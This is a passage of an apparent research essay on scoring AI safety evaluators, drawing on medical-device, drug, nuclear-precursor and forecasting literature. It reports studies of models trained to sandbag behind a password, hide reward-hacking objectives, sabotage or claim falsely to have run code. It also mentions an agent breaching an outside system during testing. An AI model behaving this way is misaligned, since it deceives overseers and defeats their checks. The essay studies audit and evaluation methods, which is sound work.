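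Comparing evaluators doesn't help with systems that all of them refuse. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, such cases never enter the data. A scorer can then only work out the possible range of harms. The strict evaluator approved 70 systems and saw 3 harms, so between 3 and 33 of the original 100 would have caused harm. That range is too wide to be much use. Better methods can narrow it, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers when the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information.

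When an evaluator refuses to certify a frontier AI system, the best available way to check that decision is probably a limited release, in which a few vetted users try the system under close monitoring. This produces some outcomes while limiting exposure. If another developer releases a similar model, its record also gives weak evidence. But nobody should release a system that might help someone start a pandemic just to find out whether the refusal was right, so wrong refusals of that kind will mostly go undetected.

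### Warnings that work

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident if the developer releases it as is, and a 1% chance if the developer first fixes a certain weakness. The developer will fix the weakness only if the evaluator puts the risk above 5%. Any estimate above 5% therefore leads the developer to lower the risk to 1%, and any other estimate leaves it at 10%, so whatever single number the evaluator gives will be wrong.

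Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse forecasts that change the events they are about. In one of their examples, a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. They propose making the forecast conditional on the response. A safety evaluator would give a 10% chance of harm if the system is released as is and a 1% chance if it is fixed, and both numbers can be right whatever the developer does. The scorer uses only the forecast whose condition came true.

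Leaving a warning unscored when developers follow it protects honest evaluators from appearing wrong because their warning worked, but it also gives them no credit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, so nobody can observe how much misuse there would have been without them. An evaluator who always exaggerated the danger of releasing a model as is would never be penalized if developers always followed the warnings.

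Evaluators can even gain by exaggerating the risk. Suppose an evaluator believes the risk is 4% if a model is released as is and 1% if it is fixed first, and the developer will make the fix only if the reported risk is above 5%. If the evaluator honestly reports 4%, the model is released unfixed and the evaluator's expected Brier score is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. If the evaluator reports 6% instead, the developer makes the fix and only the 1% forecast is scored, for an expected score of 0.0099 (lower is better). Nobody can catch the exaggeration, because the unfixed model is never released and the 6% forecast can't be tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that scoring rules which reward honesty for ordinary forecasts can't be relied on to do so here.

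There are several partial solutions, each with a drawback. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes one, which is to leave the decision partly to chance. If the developer randomly skips the fix in one of every 20 cases, whatever the forecast, and the scorer gives those cases extra weight to offset their rarity, evaluators have a reason to forecast honestly what would happen both with and without the fix. A company could do this with minor flaws by giving some users a fix later than others, but it would be reckless to do it with anything that could help someone build a weapon.

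Another fix removes the evaluator's reward for steering towards the easier forecast. The evaluator above gained only from the uncertainty term in the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), which is smaller for the safer model. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate that term from the outcomes and remove it from the score. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each decision the developer might make, so it suits small, frequent decisions better than the release of a frontier model.

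For serious AI risks, it would be more practical to keep a copy of the unfixed model and let an independent team try to exploit the weakness. The evaluator could forecast whether the team will succeed, which can be scored whether or not the developer makes the fix. The test would show whether the weakness was real, but not whether 10% was the right probability of an incident in the outside world.

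Even a conditional forecast can change the outcome if people other than the developer respond to it. A published warning could draw attackers to a model that the developer releases unfixed, or make its customers more careful. The risk "if released as is" would then depend on what the evaluator had said. Sealing the forecast until the scoring date would solve this, but the public would get no warning.

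### Harder cases

An evaluator who takes on dangerous systems will see more harms than an equally good one who avoids them. Skill scores account for this when evaluators state probabilities. When the record contains only approvals, without probabilities, the usual method is *risk adjustment*, which surgeon report cards also use to account for sicker patients. The scorer estimates how many harms an average evaluator would have seen with the same mix of cases and compares that estimate with the actual number.

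In the device data of Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so the number of recalls to expect can depend heavily on the mix of devices a reviewer clears. If one reviewer cleared 80 combined devices and 20 software-only ones, and another cleared 20 and 80, the average rates would give about 10.1 expected recalls for the first and 4.1 for the second. If the first reviewer's devices then had eight recalls and the second's had six, the first would have more recalls in total but 21% fewer than expected, while the second would have 46% more than expected.

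When adjusting for difficulty, a scorer should count only features that the evaluator could not control, such as the type of system or its intended users. Ren and colleagues included problems discovered after approval in their model, which is reasonable for identifying what is associated with recalls. Adjusting an evaluator's track record for those problems would excuse the evaluator for missing them. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. A reviewer who clears devices without such studies takes an avoidable risk, so adjusting for missing studies would hide bad judgement.

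The adjustments have to be estimated from observed harms, and frontier AI has few. Even with 43 recalls, Ren's team could only estimate that combining software with hardware multiplied the risk of recall by between 1.9 and 10.7, after controlling for other features.

Differences in what studies count as a safety problem can also be mistaken for differences in how difficult the cases are. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence, compared with 23% of the drugs in Doernberg's study. But the cancer study also counted routine additions to the warnings on a drug's label, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The rates were closer for new warnings of the most prominent kind, which affected 11.5% of the cancer drugs and, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety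 Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 14.5% of the wider group.

### Harms are found where people look

Serious recalls affected 40.0% of high-risk medical devices for which the FDA had required further studies after approval, and 22.6% of the others, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. We can't tell from the recall figures alone whether the rates differ because the FDA required studies of the more dangerous devices or because the studies uncovered problems that went unnoticed in the other devices.

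The number of users also affects how soon harms are detected. In Doernberg's study, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach their first safety action as comparable drugs, and the researchers took this as a sign that problems are hard to detect among few patients. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues examined but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, but they did not adjust for the number of units in use, and a fault in a widely used device is more likely to be noticed.

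Public records of AI incidents have the same problem in a worse form. The best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. A harm enters either one only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells others, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is therefore much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

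Slow harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a similar point about models that pursue hidden goals, since most cases so far are technical and involve no deaths. Companies also report few incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

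Changes in the number of entries can be just as misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The researchers then estimated the true scale, mainly by applying OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. By their estimate, conversations with bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations in which users sought this kind of help rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to about 33%. The estimate is rough, and the researchers calculated from their own model only a 59% chance that the rate had fallen while use grew. Still, an evaluator who had predicted safer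 chatbots might deserve credit that they would not get if scored by a count of news stories.

A company's own figures on harm depend on how hard it looks for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that numbers such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts partly reflect spending on detection. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into outside systems by searching its transcripts, and a rival that never searched would have nothing to disclose. If scorers counted only disclosed incidents, the evaluator who had certified the rival's model would score higher than the one who had certified Anthropic's.

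Even after decades of accident investigation in aviation, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to figures in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). Harms that nobody notices are a much bigger problem than missing reports on known accidents.

Once an incident is known, someone has to decide whose certificate it counts against. Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish the organisation that provides an AI system from the one that deploys it, and some incidents involve both. In one case they mention, hackers exploited a Meta AI system, and the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on another company's model, switches off a filter, and a patient is harmed. The incident should not count against the evaluator who certified the model with its filters on, but it probably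 should count against one who certified the hospital's chatbot. News reports seldom contain enough detail to settle this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that developers and deployers can collect the detailed data, but outsiders can't analyse incidents while the records stay inside the company.

Mandatory incident reporting would make companies disclose more of what they know, but would not reveal harms that nobody has noticed. The fairest way to look for those would be for an independent team to take a random sample of each certified system's conversations or actions, with privacy protections, and check every sample in the same way. This would give comparable failure rates for systems that attract headlines and systems that don't. It would work for anything visible in the logs, such as an agent getting around its permissions, but would miss whatever a user did after closing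 the chat.

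## Judging evaluators before the harms are known

A scorer who waits for catastrophes may wait for decades, and may never hear of some harms. The scorer can instead study near misses, test evaluators on systems with known faults, or compare the evaluators' forecasts with those of other forecasters.

### Near misses

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began estimating how likely near misses were to have damaged a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. Nuclear plants have to report certain shutdowns and equipment failures, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts add the failures to a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that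 the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Some precursors begin with an accident. In 1996 a short circuit during a storm cut the Catawba 2 reactor off from the grid, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to close a faulty breaker and connect an emergency generator. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. In other cases a safeguard is out of order without an accident. If a generator fails its monthly test, for instance, it may have been useless since the previous test. Analysts work out how much this raised the risk over those weeks, and check whether a second generator was also out of service for part of the time.

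*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, when plants filed 165 reports. There were 74 precursors over the preceding decade, and two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the total risk, which a plain count of near misses would not have shown. The NRC uses the results partly to check whether its own oversight works, so the programme is a track record of sorts for the regulator.

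Both kinds of precursor have counterparts in AI. When Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside company's system during a test, something had gone wrong and other barriers still stood between that event and a disaster. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters was a safeguard out of order. To see how a scorer might use the gap, suppose that two serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon reach the model. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 of them leads to an attack while the filter works, and 1 in 1,000 while it doesn't. The gap then added

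> 2 × (11/12) × (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.17%

to the chance of an attack. An evaluator who had certified the year's risk at 0.1% would look too optimistic, even though nobody was hurt.

As with road crashes, minor and severe nuclear events can have different causes. This is less of a problem for the NRC's method, which weights each event by how far it went along a known path to core damage. A worker's broken ankle, for example, gets no weight. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, an event the NRC rates as a significant precursor. Eighteen months later a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

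That example benefits from hindsight, since the programme began after the accident. The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a slightly better check. The probabilities for events from 1973 up to the accident add up to about 0.9 expected core-damage accidents, and one happened. Those for later events add up to about 0.11, and no American power reactor has had such an accident since. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978, supply more than three-quarters of the first total, and the analysts already knew about Three Mile Island when they built their methods.

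The reply to the objection also covers only the paths to harm that someone has thought to model. An engineer started the Browns Ferry fire by using a candle to look for air leaks, and the NRC estimates a 40% chance that the fire would have damaged the core. Yet most of the NRC's plant models in 2024 left out fires inside the plant, so analysts had to judge that risk separately.

Estimating how likely an incident was to lead to a catastrophe is much harder for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear engineers know which pumps have to fail before a core melts, but nobody has a tested list of the steps between an AI agent escaping its test environment and a catastrophe. One analyst could therefore put the probability that an escape leads to catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. Scoring an evaluator against either number would mostly measure whether the evaluator agreed with the analyst.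 The method is more promising for safeguards against misuse, where a developer can list the layers an attacker must get through and measure how often each one fails.

### Planted faults

Medical laboratories take a more direct test. Under American rules based on a 1988 law, an outside programme sends them samples whose contents it already knows, typically five at a time, three times a year. For most substances, a laboratory must get at least four of the five right. Staff must test the samples as they would test patients' samples, and may not compare answers with another laboratory. One round is weak evidence, because a laboratory that is right only 80% of the time still passes 74% of rounds, but results from several rounds together are stronger evidence.

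AI researchers can do something similar by training a fault into a model and asking evaluators to find it. This lets the organiser make faults as common in the test as they like. Suppose one evaluator finds 80% of planted faults and another finds 50%. If we require a difference of two standard errors, about 18 faults are enough to tell them apart, whereas it took about 1,070 systems to tell an evaluator who said 1% from one who said 0.1%.

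In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

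*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder exercise at the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless models. One team prepared five models for another to audit. Two were "sandbaggers", which hid what they could do by performing badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it found the second sandbagger but still got only two of five right, one fewer than if it had labelled every model harmless.

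The auditors also had to state how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any harmless model. Applying the log or Brier score to such numbers would show whether an auditor was badly wrong or only unsure.

Anthropic has tested its own audit with better results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which a person working with an automated agent found all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and there were only three of them. A method that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. An automated agent had earlier found seven of ten planted behaviours,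 according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

For AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 faults, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and passed if any of its ten guesses described the fault. It passed 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied passages for the examined model to continue.

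These averages combine very different results for different types of model. When models had learned their fault from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools. When models had learned it from example conversations and received the stricter training, investigators succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator could therefore do very well on one set of planted faults and poorly on another. The benchmark is also a poor measure of false alarms, because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

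False alarms matter more in real work, where faults are rarer than in tests. Take an evaluator who catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the models in a test are faulty, 90% of the flagged models are faulty. If one real model in 100 is faulty, only about 8% of the flagged models are, and an evaluator who was still 90% sure of each flag would be far too alarmed. A planted-fault test also can't show whether evaluators know how likely the faults they find are to cause harm.

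### How realistic the test is

A planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow topic and found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training revealed what the training was about. The traces were strong enough to mask those of ordinary chat training. They were probably also much stronger than realistic training would leave.

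Careless training can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained new versions of 80 published models with hidden decision rules, doing less damage to the models' general abilities. One technique, which reads a model's intermediate predictions from its inner layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Sometimes the fault is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass a check specified in advance. It would be unfair to mark down an auditor for missing the behaviour in the other six.

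The password in the sandbagging contest has a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to underperform is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to how a model would learn to underperform by accident. A model that learned by accident might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its strategy in writing, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditors' methods.

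Natural faults that someone has already found through a large search would make better test items. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, which other researchers discovered with a large automated search for prompts that trigger odd behaviour. Kane's team then showed that a method requiring far less computation points to the same fault. They trained the model to show the behaviour but let only 5% of an add-on's weights change. The behaviour reached 64% of the level that full training produced, compared with 0% for two behaviours that the search had looked for and not found, one of which was lashing out at users. An organiser could keep the results of such a search secret, ask evaluators to assess the model, and compare their findings with the results. This would test evaluators on a fault that nobody designed, although even a large search may miss some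 faults.

Evaluators in these exercises also know they are taking a test. The investigator in AuditBench is told to find a planted behaviour, while an evaluator of a real release doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has a client waiting for the result. Medical laboratories are also tempted to take extra care with samples sent to test them, so their rules require staff to handle these like patients' samples.

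The best remedy is an unannounced test. A developer could secretly train a fault into a copy of a model it was about to release, and give that copy to its outside evaluators as if it were the real one. This would be expensive, and harder to hide from evaluators who work inside the company and can watch the training. Each test would also need a new fault, because evaluators can't be tested again on a fault they already know. AuditBench's models and training data are public, so evaluators could already know its faults.

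### Scoring forecasters against each other

When nobody can observe the outcome, forecasters can still be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into two groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median forecast, so someone who expects the others to work hard and answer honestly does best by doing the same.

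Suppose the other group's median forecast is a 1% chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The penalty is the squared distance from that median, so an evaluator who says 2% gets 0.0001 and one who says 6% gets 0.0025. The scorer can calculate both penalties the same day. But if the true risk is 6%, the more accurate evaluator gets the larger penalty, and no one can detect the error from the scores alone.

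Forecasters might also agree on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by being the only one to switch. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, the other two must do it too to win. The method therefore needs forecasters whom the others trust to make an effort.

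In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases, all to be settled within four weeks. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table shows the median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

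| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters, also scored on accuracy | 17 | −0.87 |

The difference between the matching and accuracy groups could easily be chance, but both clearly did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate about as much effort as a prize for accuracy. But the target was a panel of people who were good at these questions, and everyone could look up recent figures. The experiment doesn't show that a panel would be right about AI catastrophes, on which nobody has a comparable record.

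The method also discourages forecasters from using private information. An evaluator who has read a developer's confidential logs might believe the risk is 5% but expect the other group, which has not seen them, to say 1%. The evaluator would then score better by reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams won't help an embedded evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, whose access is the main reason to ask for their opinion.

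Paying evaluators for agreement can also suppress warnings. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test gives an alarming result for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Two evaluators each run their own version of the test. An evaluator who gets an alarming result should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 47%, and the chance that the other evaluator also got an alarming result at only 43%. If they are paid just for matching, the evaluator is more likely to be paid for reporting that nothing was wrong.

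*Peer prediction* corrects for this by treating each report as a forecast of the other evaluator's report. In the example, the scorer would turn an alarming report into a 43% forecast that the other report will also be alarming, and a reassuring report into a 12% forecast. Under the Brier score, an evaluator who saw an alarming result expects a penalty of 0.245 for reporting it and 0.343 for hiding it, if the other evaluator is honest. To set the two forecasts, the scorer needs to know how reliable the tests are. If both evaluators always report that nothing is wrong, neither gains by being the first to report an alarming result.

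*Surrogate scoring*, which Liu and colleagues developed in 2020, uses other people's forecasts to guess whether the harm occurred and then corrects for the guess being unreliable. Say that the guess misses a share m of real harms and raises a false alarm in a share f of harmless cases. If an evaluator's forecast would score s₁ if the harm happened and s₀ if it didn't, the corrected scores are

> guess is "harm": [(1 − f)s₁ − m·s₀] / (1 − m − f)
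>
> guess is "no harm": [(1 − m)s₀ − f·s₁] / (1 − m − f)

With m at 20% and f at 10%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.604 if the guess is "harm" and 0.033 if it is "no harm". If the harm happened, the guess is right 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033, or 0.49. This equals the forecast's Brier score against the true outcome, and the two also match if there was no harm. The correction works only if the scorer knows m and f. Without true outcomes, the scorer has to estimate m and f from how often forecasters agree, which usually means assuming that forecasters make mistakes independently.

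All three methods fail when forecasters share a mistake, as they have with AI. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term threats to humanity and about questions that would be settled sooner. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A superforecaster who said 2.3% would have matched the group but received a log score of 3.8 after the result. One who said 40% would have looked like an outlier but scored 0.9, which is much better because lower log scores are more accurate.

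AI evaluators could share a mistake in the same way. If all but one of them trusted a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, the one who didn't would get the worst score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for questions such as long-range scenarios. It is a reasonable supplement for encouraging effort when no outcome is available, but a poor basis for deciding which of two disagreeing evaluators to believe.

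### Whether the substitutes predict real outcomes

The 2022 tournament is also one of the few that compared short-term accuracy with judgements about catastrophes. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100.

Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions. Nobody will know for decades whose estimates for 2100 were best, and if some of the forecasters who were accurate in the short term turn out to be right, the same skill may be the reason. But for now, short-term scores can't settle the disagreement. They also barely separated the groups of participants, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public did far worse, so the scores could at least identify people with little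 skill.

The scorer's choice of short-term questions matters. Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. But on four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Evaluators should therefore be scored on questions close to those their certifications address. However, all four measures rose faster than most people expected, so anyone who generally expected fast AI progress would have done well on all four.

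Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A substitute made up of such questions would reward evaluators for saying all is well, just as a clean record does. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, so an average of several evaluators' judgments may be a better guide than the best-scoring evaluator's alone.

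There is even less evidence for judging evaluators by planted faults, since none of these exercises compared auditors' results with harms that later came to light. A direct test would have the same evaluators look for planted faults and forecast ordinary misbehaviour after release, then compare their scores on the two tasks. The field may be too small for a clear answer. With ten evaluators, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

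## How scoring changes what evaluators say

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from evaluators who want the best expected score. Most evaluators care more about benefits that can depend on the score, such as clients, funding or first place in a ranking. When they do depend on it, an evaluator can gain more from a dishonest forecast than from an honest one, even though the scoring rule is still proper.

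### Rankings reward extreme forecasts

Suppose two evaluators assess the same system, and the one with the better Brier score wins a contract. The first believes the risk of harm is 2% and expects the second to say 1%. If the first says 2%, it wins only if the system causes harm, so by its own estimate it has a 2% chance of winning. If it says 0.5% instead, it wins if the system causes no harm, which raises its estimated chance to 98%.

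In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Some real competitors behave this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results. Landgraf modelled the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

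Longer records weaken the temptation to understate risk. If both evaluators assess fifty systems, each with an independent 2% risk of causing harm, the honest 2% forecasts score better than the rival's 1% forecasts if at least one system causes harm, which happens 64% of the time. Forecasts of 1%, or even 0.5%, would score better only if all fifty were harmless, which happens 36% of the time. In this example, the honest evaluator becomes more likely to get the better score at about 35 systems, which is more than most AI evaluators have assessed.

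Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if it picks the winner by a fixed rule. Their repair is to pick the winner by a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two evaluators and one system, each one's chance of winning could be

> 1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)/2

An evaluator can't change its rival's score, so it can improve its odds of winning the lottery only by improving its own expected Brier score, which it does by reporting the probability it believes. But when harms are rare, the lottery barely favors the more accurate evaluator. An evaluator that correctly says 2% beats one that says 1% with a probability of only 50.005%.

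For longer records, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. In the example, though, the better evaluator's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 400 million systems. Paying each evaluator according to its own score, with no prize for coming first, would be more practical, although clients could still rank the evaluators themselves.

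### Staying close to the others

Reputation can also push evaluators towards the consensus, because an evaluator who is wrong along with everyone else has an excuse. Suppose four evaluators put a model's risk of causing harm at 1% and a fifth believes it is 5%. If the fifth reports 5% and no harm occurs, clients may consider it alarmist, costing it $1 million in business. If it reports 1% and the model causes harm, all five share the blame. Ignoring any credit for a correct warning, the fifth evaluator does better by reporting 1% unless its share of the blame would cost more than $19 million.

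The log score would favour the honest 5% on average, but 95% of the time the fifth evaluator would have the worst score of the five. Clients here unintentionally reward agreement, which reciprocal scoring does by design. Collecting all the forecasts before any evaluator sees the others' would help, although experienced evaluators can often guess what their colleagues will say.

Scoring can push evaluators either to stand out or to agree with one another. A new evaluator with no reputation to lose may gain more from standing out, while an established one may prefer to agree with the others so that, if it is wrong, they are wrong too.

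### Refusing to approve anything risky

Wrong refusals usually go unnoticed, so an evaluator can protect itself by refusing. In the earlier example, where a wrong approval was 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best policy was to approve systems with a risk below 5%. An evaluator acting in its own interest may use a very different threshold. If each approval brings it $100,000 in future business and it must pay $50 million when an approved system causes harm, it will approve only systems with a risk below 0.2%. It will refuse every system between 0.2% and 5%, although the public would be better off if those were approved. If the payment is only $1 million, it will approve systems with a risk of up to 10%.

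Asking for probabilities and scoring all of them removes some of this pressure, because an evaluator who always says 20% will get a bad score. This scoring doesn't help if courts and newspapers look only at the disasters. Evaluators can also decline to give a verdict. Sometimes that is the right answer, but a record should list the cases they declined. Otherwise, they could improve their scores by skipping the difficult ones.

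### The hidden chance of disaster

An evaluator might believe that each system it certifies has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, but report the risk as 0.1%. If the 2% figure is right, the chance that ten such systems all turn out harmless is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so about sixteen out of twenty such evaluators would have clean records after ten certificates each. A careful evaluator whose systems really had a 0.1% risk would have a clean record 99% of the time, and nobody could tell the two clean records apart.

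The log score penalises the understatement on average, but usually not within ten certificates:

| Log score (lower is better) | Honest evaluator, says 2% | Dishonest evaluator, says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless system | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| One harmful system | 3.91 | 6.91 |
| Expected score per system | 0.098 | 0.139 |
| Total for ten harmless systems | 0.202 | 0.010 |

If an evaluator certifies ten systems as having a 0.1% risk of causing harm when the risk is really 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of them will cause harm and that clients who simply look for a clean record will be fooled. A reader who weighed the evidence properly would hardly be impressed, because a clean record over ten systems is only 1.2 times as likely at a risk of 0.1% as at 2%. The deception becomes more likely than not to fail only after about 35 certificates.

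*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how far this kind of imitation can go in finance. A hedge fund manager with no skill can sell options that pay the buyer if an unlikely market event occurs. The manager adds the buyers' money to the fund, which makes its returns look excellent, but the fund loses everything if the event occurs.

Say that a skilled manager multiplies the fund's value by xₜ in year t, over and above what an ordinary investment would earn. An unskilled manager can produce the same gain by selling enough options, and the fund will survive the year with a probability of at least 1/xₜ. On average this achieves nothing, since a gain of xₜ with probability 1/xₜ only breaks even. But the chance of matching the skilled manager for T years in a row is at least

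> 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The unskilled manager has at least a 38.6% chance of showing excess returns of 10% a year for ten years straight. Foster and Young calculate the fees for a fund that starts with $100 million, when safe investments earn 5% a year and the manager takes the usual 2% of the fund plus 20% of the gains. Over ten years, the unskilled manager would earn more than $40 million on average, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled one.

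The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. It also matters little to investors whether the imitator is a fraud or sincerely believes in a strategy that hides a risk of ruin. Likewise, an evaluator who honestly but wrongly believes that the risk is 0.1% will build the same record as one who is lying. Imitating skill is also easier for evaluators than for fund managers, who have to arrange trades.

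### Clawbacks, bonds and liability

Suppose developers will pay $1 million above costs for a certificate that puts a system's risk at 0.1%, and nothing for one that puts it at 2%. An evaluator that assesses ten systems with a 2% risk would earn nothing by reporting it honestly. If it certified them one after another at 0.1% and went out of business at the first harm, it would earn an average of $9.1 million. Under a full clawback, it would have to return all its earnings if any of the ten systems caused harm, but it would still keep $10 million 82% of the time, for an average of $8.2 million.

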